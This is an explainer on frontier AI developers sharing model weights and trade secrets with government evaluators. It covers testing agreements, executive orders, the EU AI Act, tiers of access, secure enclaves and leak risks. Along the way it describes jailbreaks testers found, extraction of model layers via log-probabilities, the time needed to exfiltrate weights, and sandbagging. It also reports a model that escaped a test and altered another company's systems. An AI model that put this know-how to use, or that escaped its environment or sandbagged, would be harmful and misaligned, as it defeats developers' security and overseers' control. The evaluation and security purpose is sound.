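# Sharing AI model weights and trade secrets with government: leak risk, later export controls and the expertise gap

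## What governments ask AI companies to disclose, and whether a company can refuse

Government access to frontier AI models means that AI companies let public officials examine their strongest systems, often along with closely guarded technical details. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States, a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Much of the examination is pre-release review, in which the government tests a model before its developer releases it to partners or the public.

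Requests of this kind became more pressing in 2026. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), a report in the security trade press, connects the change with Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws. The government asks because a model that can break into a hospital's network can do so on the day it comes out, and officials who first see it that day have no time to prepare. Companies are cautious because some of what officials ask for would be very valuable to a rival, a criminal or a foreign state.

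### Model weights

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them a little at a time, using enormous amounts of text, code and images, until the model's outputs are good. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, describes weights as the values that control a model's output, and points out that anyone who downloads them can modify the model and run it on their own or rented computers. A model is open if its developer publishes the weights. The developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers or those of a trusted cloud provider, and customers only send prompts and receive answers.

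The main expense is finding the numbers that make up a model's weights. Researchers use a rule of thumb that training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) takes about 6 × *N* × *D* arithmetic operations, while generating one token with the finished model takes about 2 × *N*. Training therefore takes about as much computation as generating 3 × *D* tokens. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, someone who obtained its weights and generated a billion tokens, several thousand books' worth, would do roughly one 45,000th of the computation used to train it. The formula leaves out failed experiments, later stages of training, data and salaries, which the developer also paid for and the holder of a copy did not. The file is also easy to move. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

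A developer also loses control of a model once someone else has a copy of its weights. Some of the safeguards that should stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks, such as filters and monitoring, run on the developer's servers and do not come with the weights. Others are built in through training, but MacCarthy notes that people can sometimes remove these from open models in minutes. A company can close a customer's account or fix a fault in a model it hosts, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights.

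A copy of a model's weights does not give its holder the ability to build the next model. Frontier models lose their lead within months, so the know-how behind them may be worth more over a few years than any one set of weights.

### The other material

That know-how and much other information is held in documents, code and staff members' heads. Much of it qualifies as a trade secret, which is valuable business information that is legally protected only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The table lists the main kinds. In the table, a jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and red-teaming is deliberately attacking a model to find its weak points.

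| Material | What an outsider would gain from it |
| --- | --- |
| Versions of a model with safeguards reduced or removed | The model's dangerous abilities, with no need to find a jailbreak |
| Safeguard designs | Knowledge of what triggers a refusal or an alert, and so of how to avoid one |
| Training methods and model architecture | Much of what a rival with its own chips needs to build a comparable model, and a later one |
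| Training data and its sources | A shortcut for rivals, and evidence for copyright claims |
| Test and red-teaming results | A list of weaknesses, some of them still open |
| Plans for unreleased models | Release dates and expected abilities, of interest to competitors and investors |

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, acknowledges that developers often supply American officials with versions of their models that have reduced or removed safeguards. There is a sound technical reason to want these versions. Testing the ordinary version shows only whether the safeguards hold, and a security agency most needs to plan for what the model would do for someone who had defeated them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that join the newest federal programme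 can also expect "more probing questions about model architecture, training data, and red-teaming results", and may get closer security collaboration with defence and civilian agencies in return.

### The testing agreements with CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, is the government's main tester of commercial AI models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It cannot license a model or forbid its release, and SecureWorld notes that it still lacks permanent legal standing. It relies instead on agreements with companies.

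OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. Under those agreements, NIST would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. xAI had also signed by March 2025, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). On 5 May 2026, the government announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and disclosed that it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan.

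NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes what the companies have accepted. CAISI evaluates models before their public release, assesses them again after deployment, and carries out related research. By the time of the announcement, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Evaluators from across the government may take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group. The agreements also support testing in classified environments.

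A company that signs with CAISI is therefore also dealing with other government agencies. It is unclear how much material reaches them. NIST's announcement doesn't specify whether testing in a classified environment involves putting a copy of the model on government machines or only connecting securely to a model that the company hosts.

The benefits are hard to measure from outside. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first two agreements made no provision for public transparency about testing, and a count of 40 evaluations doesn't show how many of them changed a release. In one public result, reported by SecureWorld, Anthropic's earlier work with the office showed that a user could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed the faults, which improved safety. A tester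 can type both tricks into a prompt, so finding them would seem to require only query access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and receives outputs while the weights stay on the company's machines.

Companies have reasons other than public spirit to agree to this testing. SecureWorld suggests that participants help define what counts as safe AI at the national security level. It also quotes Ronald Lewis, a security executive at Black Duck, as saying that taking part signals responsibility and increases demand for security products. The testing can still be worthwhile, but these motives make a long list of signatories weak evidence that the terms are good for companies' secrets.

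Meta is also missing from the list. SecureWorld wrote in May that every major American frontier lab was taking part, but on 24 June *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the one holdout among major US developers. Meta's reply was conciliatory, judging by the quotation used as the title of *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). No announcement of a signature appears to have followed.

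Meta did sign a different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and covering internal controls, audits and board oversight, which falls well short of agreeing to let CAISI test an unreleased model.

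The government office that receives a company's material can change after the material arrives. In the autumn of 2026 the president ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" and announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and dealings with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*. CAISI, a technical office in the Commerce Department, became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. By November its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A company that shared test results with CAISI in May might reasonably wonder who was reading them by the end of the year.

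Other officials approach the same companies as customers. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which directs the national security agencies to work with industry so that their staff can widely use the most advanced frontier models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum also has defence, energy and intelligence officials cooperate with companies on data centre security, possibly through joint testing and shared information. That could give the government technical details of a company's defences through work largely separate from model testing.

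### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, three days before that memorandum, the president signed the order that now shapes pre-release review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments 60 days to design a process. In this process, the National Security Agency (NSA) acts for the War Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, for Homeland Security. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role in this part of the order, so leadership of the process has passed from a standards body to security agencies and the Treasury.

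The process starts with classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the NSA director sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and so a candidate for early review. The definition does not include biological or chemical weapons capabilities. Because the threshold is secret, a developer cannot tell from public information whether its model is covered. It has to ask or rely on what the government chooses to share. Asking about a model still under development reveals that the model exists and roughly how capable the company thinks it is.

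Once a model qualifies, the order's voluntary framework lets the developer give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also work together to choose those partners. The 30-day period ends at the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, and a company that accepts the whole framework shares the decision about who gets it with the government.

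The order never uses the word "weights". It refers throughout to "access", which could mean query access, on-site weight access (the evaluator works with the weights inside an environment that the company controls) or a transferred copy (the government holds a full copy of the weights on its own systems). The order's other uses of the word suggest query access, the mildest of the three. Section 2, for example, has CISA help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models, which is very unlikely to mean sending each of them the weights. But section 3 makes the government's access subject to "insider-risk" and intellectual-property requirements, among other protections, and these would matter most if officials held weights that they could steal. Because the text leaves the meaning open, a company has to negotiate which kind of access it will give.

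Section 3(c) of the order prevents section 3 from being read as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. On its face, this means a developer can refuse and still release its model. But section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority that other laws already give federal agencies. Section 5 also prevents companies from using the order to enforce rights in court, including any based on the order's promises of confidentiality.

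### The unpublished August framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to read it. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" does not mean the administration will broadcast them to everyone. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the framework was still not public, and no later publication has been found.

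Outsiders know about the framework's scope mostly from people who attended or heard about White House briefings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports their account that a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, with no clear definition of the last two conditions. Companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. Officials encouraged developers to share versions as close to release as possible rather than early ones. This helps companies because a nearly finished product reveals less about future plans than an experimental one. Officials from several parts of the administration will take part in the review. The same sources spoke of models "stored" in high-security environments, which fits a transferred copy better than query access, but the wording is secondhand and therefore weak evidence.

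Open models are exempt, and the framework reportedly rules out any interpretation that would restrict them after release. The exemption makes some sense with regard to company secrets, because a developer about to publish its weights has much less to lose by showing them to officials and much less to gain from an elaborate agreement to protect them. It is harder to defend as security policy. MacCarthy attributes it partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association, which aimed to stop restrictions on Chinese open models and won a broader exemption than that required. He cites Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, and MacCarthy sees no reason why that plan should excuse the successor from testing.

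The order's benchmarks measure what a model can do in cyberspace, and stripping out its safeguards doesn't remove that ability. Testing an open model is therefore useful even though anyone can strip out its safeguards afterwards, which is the usual argument for the exemption. MacCarthy's reply to that argument, that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models, for instance by further training, is weaker. If anything, open models should be tested earlier, since nobody can withdraw them once they are released. The exemption also lets a developer avoid federal review altogether by publishing its model's weights.

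### Whether a company can refuse

Under American federal law, a company can refuse. No statute requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release, CAISI works by agreement, and the order disclaims any licensing power. The Congressional Research Service considers this a weakness for the public, because the review may miss dangerous models if major developers don't take part, officials define covered models narrowly, or the time allowed is too short to find the risks.

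MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because a company that stays out risks export controls or another government measure against it. A social media post by President Trump in September gives this claim some support. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing that "we already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". But the events of 2026 fit the claim only loosely. Meta held out after its competitors had signed, and the known consequence was public pressure. Anthropic, which had given officials access before release, was the company whose models the government placed under export controls, for 18 days in June. If companies that cooperate can still be restricted, the threat of restrictions is a weaker reason to cooperate than MacCarthy supposes. Companies can lawfully refuse and have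 so far survived doing so, though one that depends on federal contracts or goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the EU compel disclosure from companies that offer general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Under Article 91, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand a provider's technical documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It may request access through an API (the interface by which other software sends prompts to a hosted model) or by "further technical means", including source code. Like the American order, the access provision does not mention weights, but the Commission could argue that "further technical means" covers them. A company that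 refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2025 as the start of providers' duties and 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's powers to enforce them.

Mandatory disclosure has some advantages for the company. A request from the European Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. An American developer can negotiate its own terms or decline to take part, which is a bigger advantage at the outset, but the executive order gives it no grounds to sue once it has handed material over. The European duties also apply only to models that a company places on the European market, so a developer can largely avoid them by keeping a model out of Europe.

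A bill before Congress would go further than either system. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to set up a programme to test advanced AI systems and evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of human control. As introduced, the bill would explicitly require developers to provide a system's weights, as well as its code and training data, on request. It would also prohibit the deployment of an advanced system whose developer had not complied, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, so a company could refuse only by keeping its system off the market.

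Hawley presents the bill as a modest step, telling Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that the aim was to "put a little more process around it". This description understates the difference between an agreement that a company can negotiate and a demand for its weights. The senators make a stronger argument in a letter obtained by Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). They write that AI agents had recently broken into public websites and systems, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Officials cannot know what companies left out if the companies choose what to show them.

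The bill has not become law, and its prospects are poor. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in mid-September 2026, as the House prepared to recess until after the November election. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies could regulate themselves, and Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax. Separate Senate negotiations had produced a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A Republican objection then stopped a safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat (Belmore, 1 October 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Bills that have not passed both chambers lapse when the present Congress ends in January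 2027, so the sponsors of S. 2938 will probably have to reintroduce it.

A bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require large developers to publish frameworks rather than share secrets with officials. The frameworks would describe, among other things, whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which has lost it support among some safety advocates and Democrats. Trahan says it would keep responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, in public view, and out of the "national security apparatus". Companies might also prefer this approach because a published framework need not contain anything worth stealing.

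For now, each company decides whether to share its model weights and trade secrets with the government, and sharing them carries three risks. The material may leak, and the Congressional Research Service warns that concentrating sensitive model details in federal systems could attract malicious actors. Officials who learn what a model can do may later use that knowledge to restrict it. They may also misjudge what they receive, and so approve a dangerous model or hold back a safe one.

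## Choosing how much access to give

Executive Order 14409 leaves open what "access" means, so a company that agrees to share a model still has to settle that. Officials have not publicly narrowed the term. In August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a national security event in Maryland that "we want access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

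Five forms of access, in rough order of increasing exposure, are queries to the released version, queries to a version with reduced safeguards, fine-tuning through an interface, on-site weight access and a transferred copy. Researchers often use a coarser scheme, based on how much of the model an evaluator can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which black-box access covers prompts and outputs, grey-box access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internals, and white-box access covers everything. The location of the weights matters at least as much for a company's security, because an evaluator can inspect a model closely without the weights leaving the developer's servers.

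### Queries to the released version

An evaluator who can only query the released version sees what a customer sees, which is enough to find out whether the safeguards hold against ordinary misuse and known jailbreaks. The company reveals little that its launch won't reveal anyway, and it can log every prompt and close the account at any time. A hostile user could train another model on the answers, but Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that models copied this way typically perform significantly worse than the original.

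Safeguards hide a model's underlying abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that limits on the number of requests can leave an evaluator with too few answers for a statistically sound result. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 10,000 attempts, the chance of seeing no such answer in *n* attempts is 0.9999ⁿ. An evaluator would therefore need about 30,000 attempts at that prompt alone to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

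Queries also reveal the test to the company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain that prompts sent through a developer's ordinary interface arrive in plain text. If those prompts end up in training data, the next model may score better without being any safer. Earlier research they cite found strong evidence of such leakage in roughly half of 31 models. A developer can promise not to keep logs, but the evaluator has to trust the promise. NSA officials can't lawfully type the government's benchmarks into an ordinary commercial service at all, because Executive Order 14409 makes those benchmarks classified.

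### Queries with safeguards reduced

A company can remove most obstacles to evaluation without showing anyone the model's internals. It can switch off the classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen prompts and answers. It can also supply a "helpful-only" version, which it has not trained to refuse requests, and let the evaluator read the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

For example, Anthropic's two models from June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share the same underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release with strong safeguards, and gave a small number of trusted partners access to Mythos 5, which has fewer. An evaluator who had tested only Fable 5 would have learned little about what Mythos 5 could do to a hospital's network.

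Charnock and colleagues put access to a helpful-only model in their lowest tier, together with ordinary queries, because the evaluator still sees only text. For the company, though, it is considerably riskier than ordinary queries. They acknowledge that a malicious evaluator, or anyone who stole the evaluator's password, could use the model to prepare a cyberattack. But the company keeps the weights, and it can watch for misuse and cut off access within minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic have given this kind of access and a little more. They gave CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, several versions of their classifiers, along with details such as classifier scores, the design of the safeguards and known vulnerabilities.

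The result still depends on the evaluator's skill. If 50 prompts fail to produce a working exploit, the model may be incapable of producing one, or the evaluator may not have found the right prompt. Reading the model's reasoning can help tell which is true, but there are far too many possible prompts to test them all, and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

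### Fine-tuning through an interface

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The evaluator uploads the examples, the company's servers train a separate copy of the model on them, and the evaluator queries that copy. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most harm a model could do. It also helps show what a thief could do with the weights after some extra training, which should matter to a security agency.

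Charnock and colleagues group fine-tuning with access to log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can read its probability directly instead of estimating it from thousands of samples. But log-probabilities also reveal details of the model's design. A language model calculates its scores for the next token by multiplying a list of *d* internal numbers by a fixed table, where *d* is the model's width. There may be 100,000 possible tokens, but their scores can vary in only *d* independent ways. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can find *d* by counting those ways. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues used this property to extract the final layer of commercial models through their public interfaces. A company can make the attack harder by returning fewer probabilities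 or adding noise, but this makes the evaluator's results somewhat less accurate.

Knowing a model's width reveals far less than having its weights. Charnock and colleagues consider this level of access "clearly within reach" for frontier companies and unlikely to pose significant security risks, and they note that companies have offered both fine-tuning and log-probabilities before. They seem right about the weights. The fine-tuned copy is more worrying, since it may be more dangerous than anything the company has made on purpose, but the company can delete it when the test ends because it is on the company's own servers.

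The evaluator also takes a risk, because its training examples pass through the company's systems. An agency can't upload classified data unless the company has machines cleared to hold it.

### On-site weight access

An evaluator with on-site access to the weights can look inside the model while it runs. They would mainly examine activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients, which measure how a small change in the weights or the input would change the output. An evaluator might collect activations from cases where a model is known to be lying and cases where it isn't, then train a simple detector to tell them apart. Such a detector could help catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. With queries alone, an evaluator may not be able to tell a model that is sandbagging from one that lacks the ability.

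The evidence that this works comes mostly from open models. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls outside access to model internals "currently highly limited". Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for high-stakes tests, but that this access tends to go to people with deep relationships with the developer, such as its own employees. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to test whether the methods carry over to closed models, though they probably will, because closed and open models have much in common.

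Since a terabyte fits on a portable drive, the company has to secure the room as well as the computer. Other industries already do this for auditors and inspectors by screening and escorting them, banning wireless devices, issuing accounts that expire automatically and logging every file they open. A company can also keep evaluators away from the files altogether. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run whatever processes they like on a model without copying its parameters. The company would still need to check the output of those processes, because a program that can read the weights can also include them in its output.

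The company can end on-site access by switching off the machine, but it can't take back what the evaluators have learned. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. This concern applies especially to CAISI's staff, who test models from most of the leading American developers.

### Testing inside a secure enclave

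Cryptographic methods offer a way to let outsiders test weights that they never see. The most developed method uses a secure enclave, an isolated area of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory. It works roughly as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign a digital fingerprint of the software running in the enclave.
2. The developer and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with the software they agreed to, before sending anything.
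3. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test prompts, both encrypted. If either side wants to hide part of its code, the enclave can confirm that the hidden part uses only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
4. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs the test and releases the result.

Whoever hosts the enclave can turn it off, but gets no other special power over it.

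Trask and colleagues tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google DeepMind's smaller proprietary models. The prompts, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a private safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, held the prompts and graded the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. The work was a real advance on a 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the British institute, which had used only GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five test questions.

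The pilot was also an unusually easy case for protecting weights, because the enclave ran on Google's own cloud and the weights never left Google's control. The evaluators had to take more on trust than Google did. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude against them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested. Google's services also helped to verify the fingerprint. Some of the code that runs Gemini was proprietary, and the team judged it too much work to replace, so AVERI accepted that it could not inspect everything. The pilot is therefore better evidence that an enclave can hide prompts from a developer than that it can protect weights from a government.

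If a government agency hosted the enclave, its staff could physically open the machine holding the weights. Researchers differ on how much that matters. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, describes memory encryption as a defence even against physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, finds that the trend has been to favour speed "even at the cost of giving up resistance to physical attacks". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for research into tamper-proofing against people with unsupervised physical access. The sceptics seem to have the better case, partly because *Attestable Audits* itself lists several kinds of successful attack on enclaves. Hosting the weights in an enclave in a government building is safer than handing over a plain copy, but less safe than leaving them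 with the developer.

Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. The survey reports a slowdown of under 7 percent for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Size is a bigger problem, since the Gemini pilot used a single chip and the largest models need many chips working together. So far, though, legal agreements and code review have taken the most effort, according to Trask and colleagues. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks this kind of protection fourth in importance and adds that it has to cover the whole path from the encrypted prompt to the encrypted answer.

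### A transferred copy

An agency with its own copy of the weights can run any test of the model, on any network, for as long as it likes. The company learns nothing about the tests, so the agency can use classified prompts without disclosing them. The agency can't test the company's filters and monitoring unless the company supplies those too.

The company hands the agency the weights and the code that runs them, which reveals the model's architecture. Only the agency can end the access, by deleting its copy, and the company has no technical way to check that no duplicate remains. Developers have therefore been reluctant to share weights this way. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

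Transferring a copy also removes one of the best protections against theft, which is a limit on how fast data can leave the building. For example, a hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each (developers often shrink weights to this size to run a model), takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it, in seconds, is 8 trillion divided by the connection speed in bits per second.

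| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
| --- | --- |
| 1 gigabit per second | 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 8 million seconds, or about 93 days |
| 160 kilobits per second | 50 million seconds, or about 19 months |

Even the slowest connection in the table would be fast enough for a team of evaluators. If they ran 100 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, the output would total 20,000 bytes, or 160 kilobits, per second. Stealing the model would require transferring far more data, because the thief would need the whole file.

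*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why such limits are attractive. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than that, whatever the method. Text compresses much better than weights, so a company can compress the answers it sends out and set a lower limit. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already uses such limits.

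Slow copying gives defenders time to notice. Brown and colleagues model this with a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief on any given day, so the thief's chance of finishing a copy that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 2 percent, a thief who needs 93 days succeeds about 15 percent of the time, and one who needs 2.2 hours almost always succeeds. Compressing the weights first would shorten the copying time, perhaps sevenfold if results on small open models hold for large ones, so a company should set its limit on copying speed well below what the uncompressed size would suggest.

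All of this assumes that the weights are still inside the company's data centre and that nobody can walk out with a drive. Once the company has handed over a copy, the recipient's network determines how fast anyone could copy it again. If the agency keeps the file on a server with an ordinary gigabit connection, copying the terabyte takes 2.2 hours instead of 93 days, and the company's monitoring won't detect it.

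### Models on classified networks

Government agencies also use frontier models for their own work. These deployments can last for years and serve thousands of people, some of them on networks that the developer's staff can't access, whereas an evaluation takes weeks and involves a few specialists. Public information about who holds the weights in these deployments is incomplete.

The clearest case of a model running on a government laboratory's machine is at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 model was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had described a plan to work with Microsoft to install a model for researchers at three laboratories. The model's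 weights must be on Venado, at least while it runs there. Public accounts don't appear to state whether the laboratory's staff can copy the weights, which could be encrypted with keys that OpenAI or Microsoft controls.

Anthropic's evidence comes from its dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply chain risk. In an April 2026 court filing, Anthropic wrote that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Anthropic asserted in the same filing that it can't manipulate Claude on classified military networks. The company repeated the point at a hearing in May, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. Anthropic had a strong reason to stress this, because the Pentagon had accused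 it of interfering in how the military uses its technology. But it also had a reason not to, because it was admitting that it couldn't stop a misuse it objected to.

A developer can lose control of its model's weights without the government having them, because a cloud contractor may hold them instead. Amazon's cloud business has begun to offer Claude at customers' own facilities, according to Nextgov's *Artificial Intelligence*, though it is unclear whether federal agencies can use the service.

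OpenAI has described a more controlled arrangement for its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon. *Our agreement with the Department of War* says deployment is limited to the cloud, OpenAI's own safety systems keep running, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. OpenAI presents this as better than Anthropic's earlier contract, so its account is partly advertising. But if the account is accurate, a developer can serve a classified customer and still keep some ability to watch and intervene.

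Some government users also seem to have no copy of the model they use. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 in June, when Anthropic suspended the model for all users during the export control dispute. An office running its own copy would not have depended on Anthropic's service, so officials may see a strong reason to ask for the weights next time.

### Matching access to the question

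Charnock and colleagues suggest matching access to the risk a model poses. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a significant jump in capability, and white-box access for a release decision that depends on the result. This is a sensible starting point, but a company can choose the level of access more precisely by asking what officials want to find out.

| What officials want to know | Least exposing access likely to tell them |
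| --- | --- |
| Do the safeguards work? | Queries to the release version |
| What could someone do after defeating the safeguards? | Queries with safeguards reduced |
| What could someone do with stolen weights and extra training? | Fine-tuning through an interface |
| Is the model hiding abilities or behaving deceptively? | On-site weight access |
| How does the model perform on secret test prompts? | Queries inside an enclave, or on company machines cleared for classified work |
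| Can staff use the model in classified work? | A separate deployment agreement |

If an agency asks for more, the company can reasonably ask what the smaller form of access failed to show. The agency will sometimes have a good answer, especially if officials suspect sandbagging. At other times, it may ask for weights because it lacks the computing power or engineers to test a large model properly, and the company can lend both. After the export controls ended, Anthropic offered government evaluators early access to models and their safeguards, significant computing power, and staff to work alongside the evaluators, but its list of commitments doesn't mention weights.

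How long evaluators have access matters as much as how deep the access is. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 calendar days, about the same length. Evaluators have often had much less. The British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. An evaluator can't do much with a model's activations in a week, so a company that grants deep access on a short schedule takes on the added risk for little benefit.

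Written information can sometimes stand in for access. OpenAI once assured METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance reveals almost nothing, but it is only as reliable as the company that gives it. Evaluators also can't answer every question from documents. Charnock and colleagues note that even an evaluator with the full training data may find it very hard to detect a backdoor through queries.

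Giving an agency a copy of the weights is hard to justify for evaluation alone. The best case for doing so is a test that has to run on a classified network when the company has no cleared machines. Even then, the company could first offer an encrypted copy that runs only inside an enclave and needs a key from the company each time it starts. The agency could run its tests in private, and the company could end access by withholding the key.

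## How shared material could leak from government

Once an agency holds nonpublic material about a model, the company depends on the agency's security as well as its own. The damage from a leak would vary with what the agency held, because weights, methods and test results are useful to different recipients and lose their value at different speeds.

### What the recipient of a leak would gain

A thief needs little else to start using stolen model weights immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two further requirements: computing power to run the model, and the model's architecture, which the thief might work out from the weights. A foreign intelligence service could meet both requirements, as could a criminal gang that rented enough chips.

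Stolen training methods are harder to use than stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen method is valuable only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without those resources could still sell the method.

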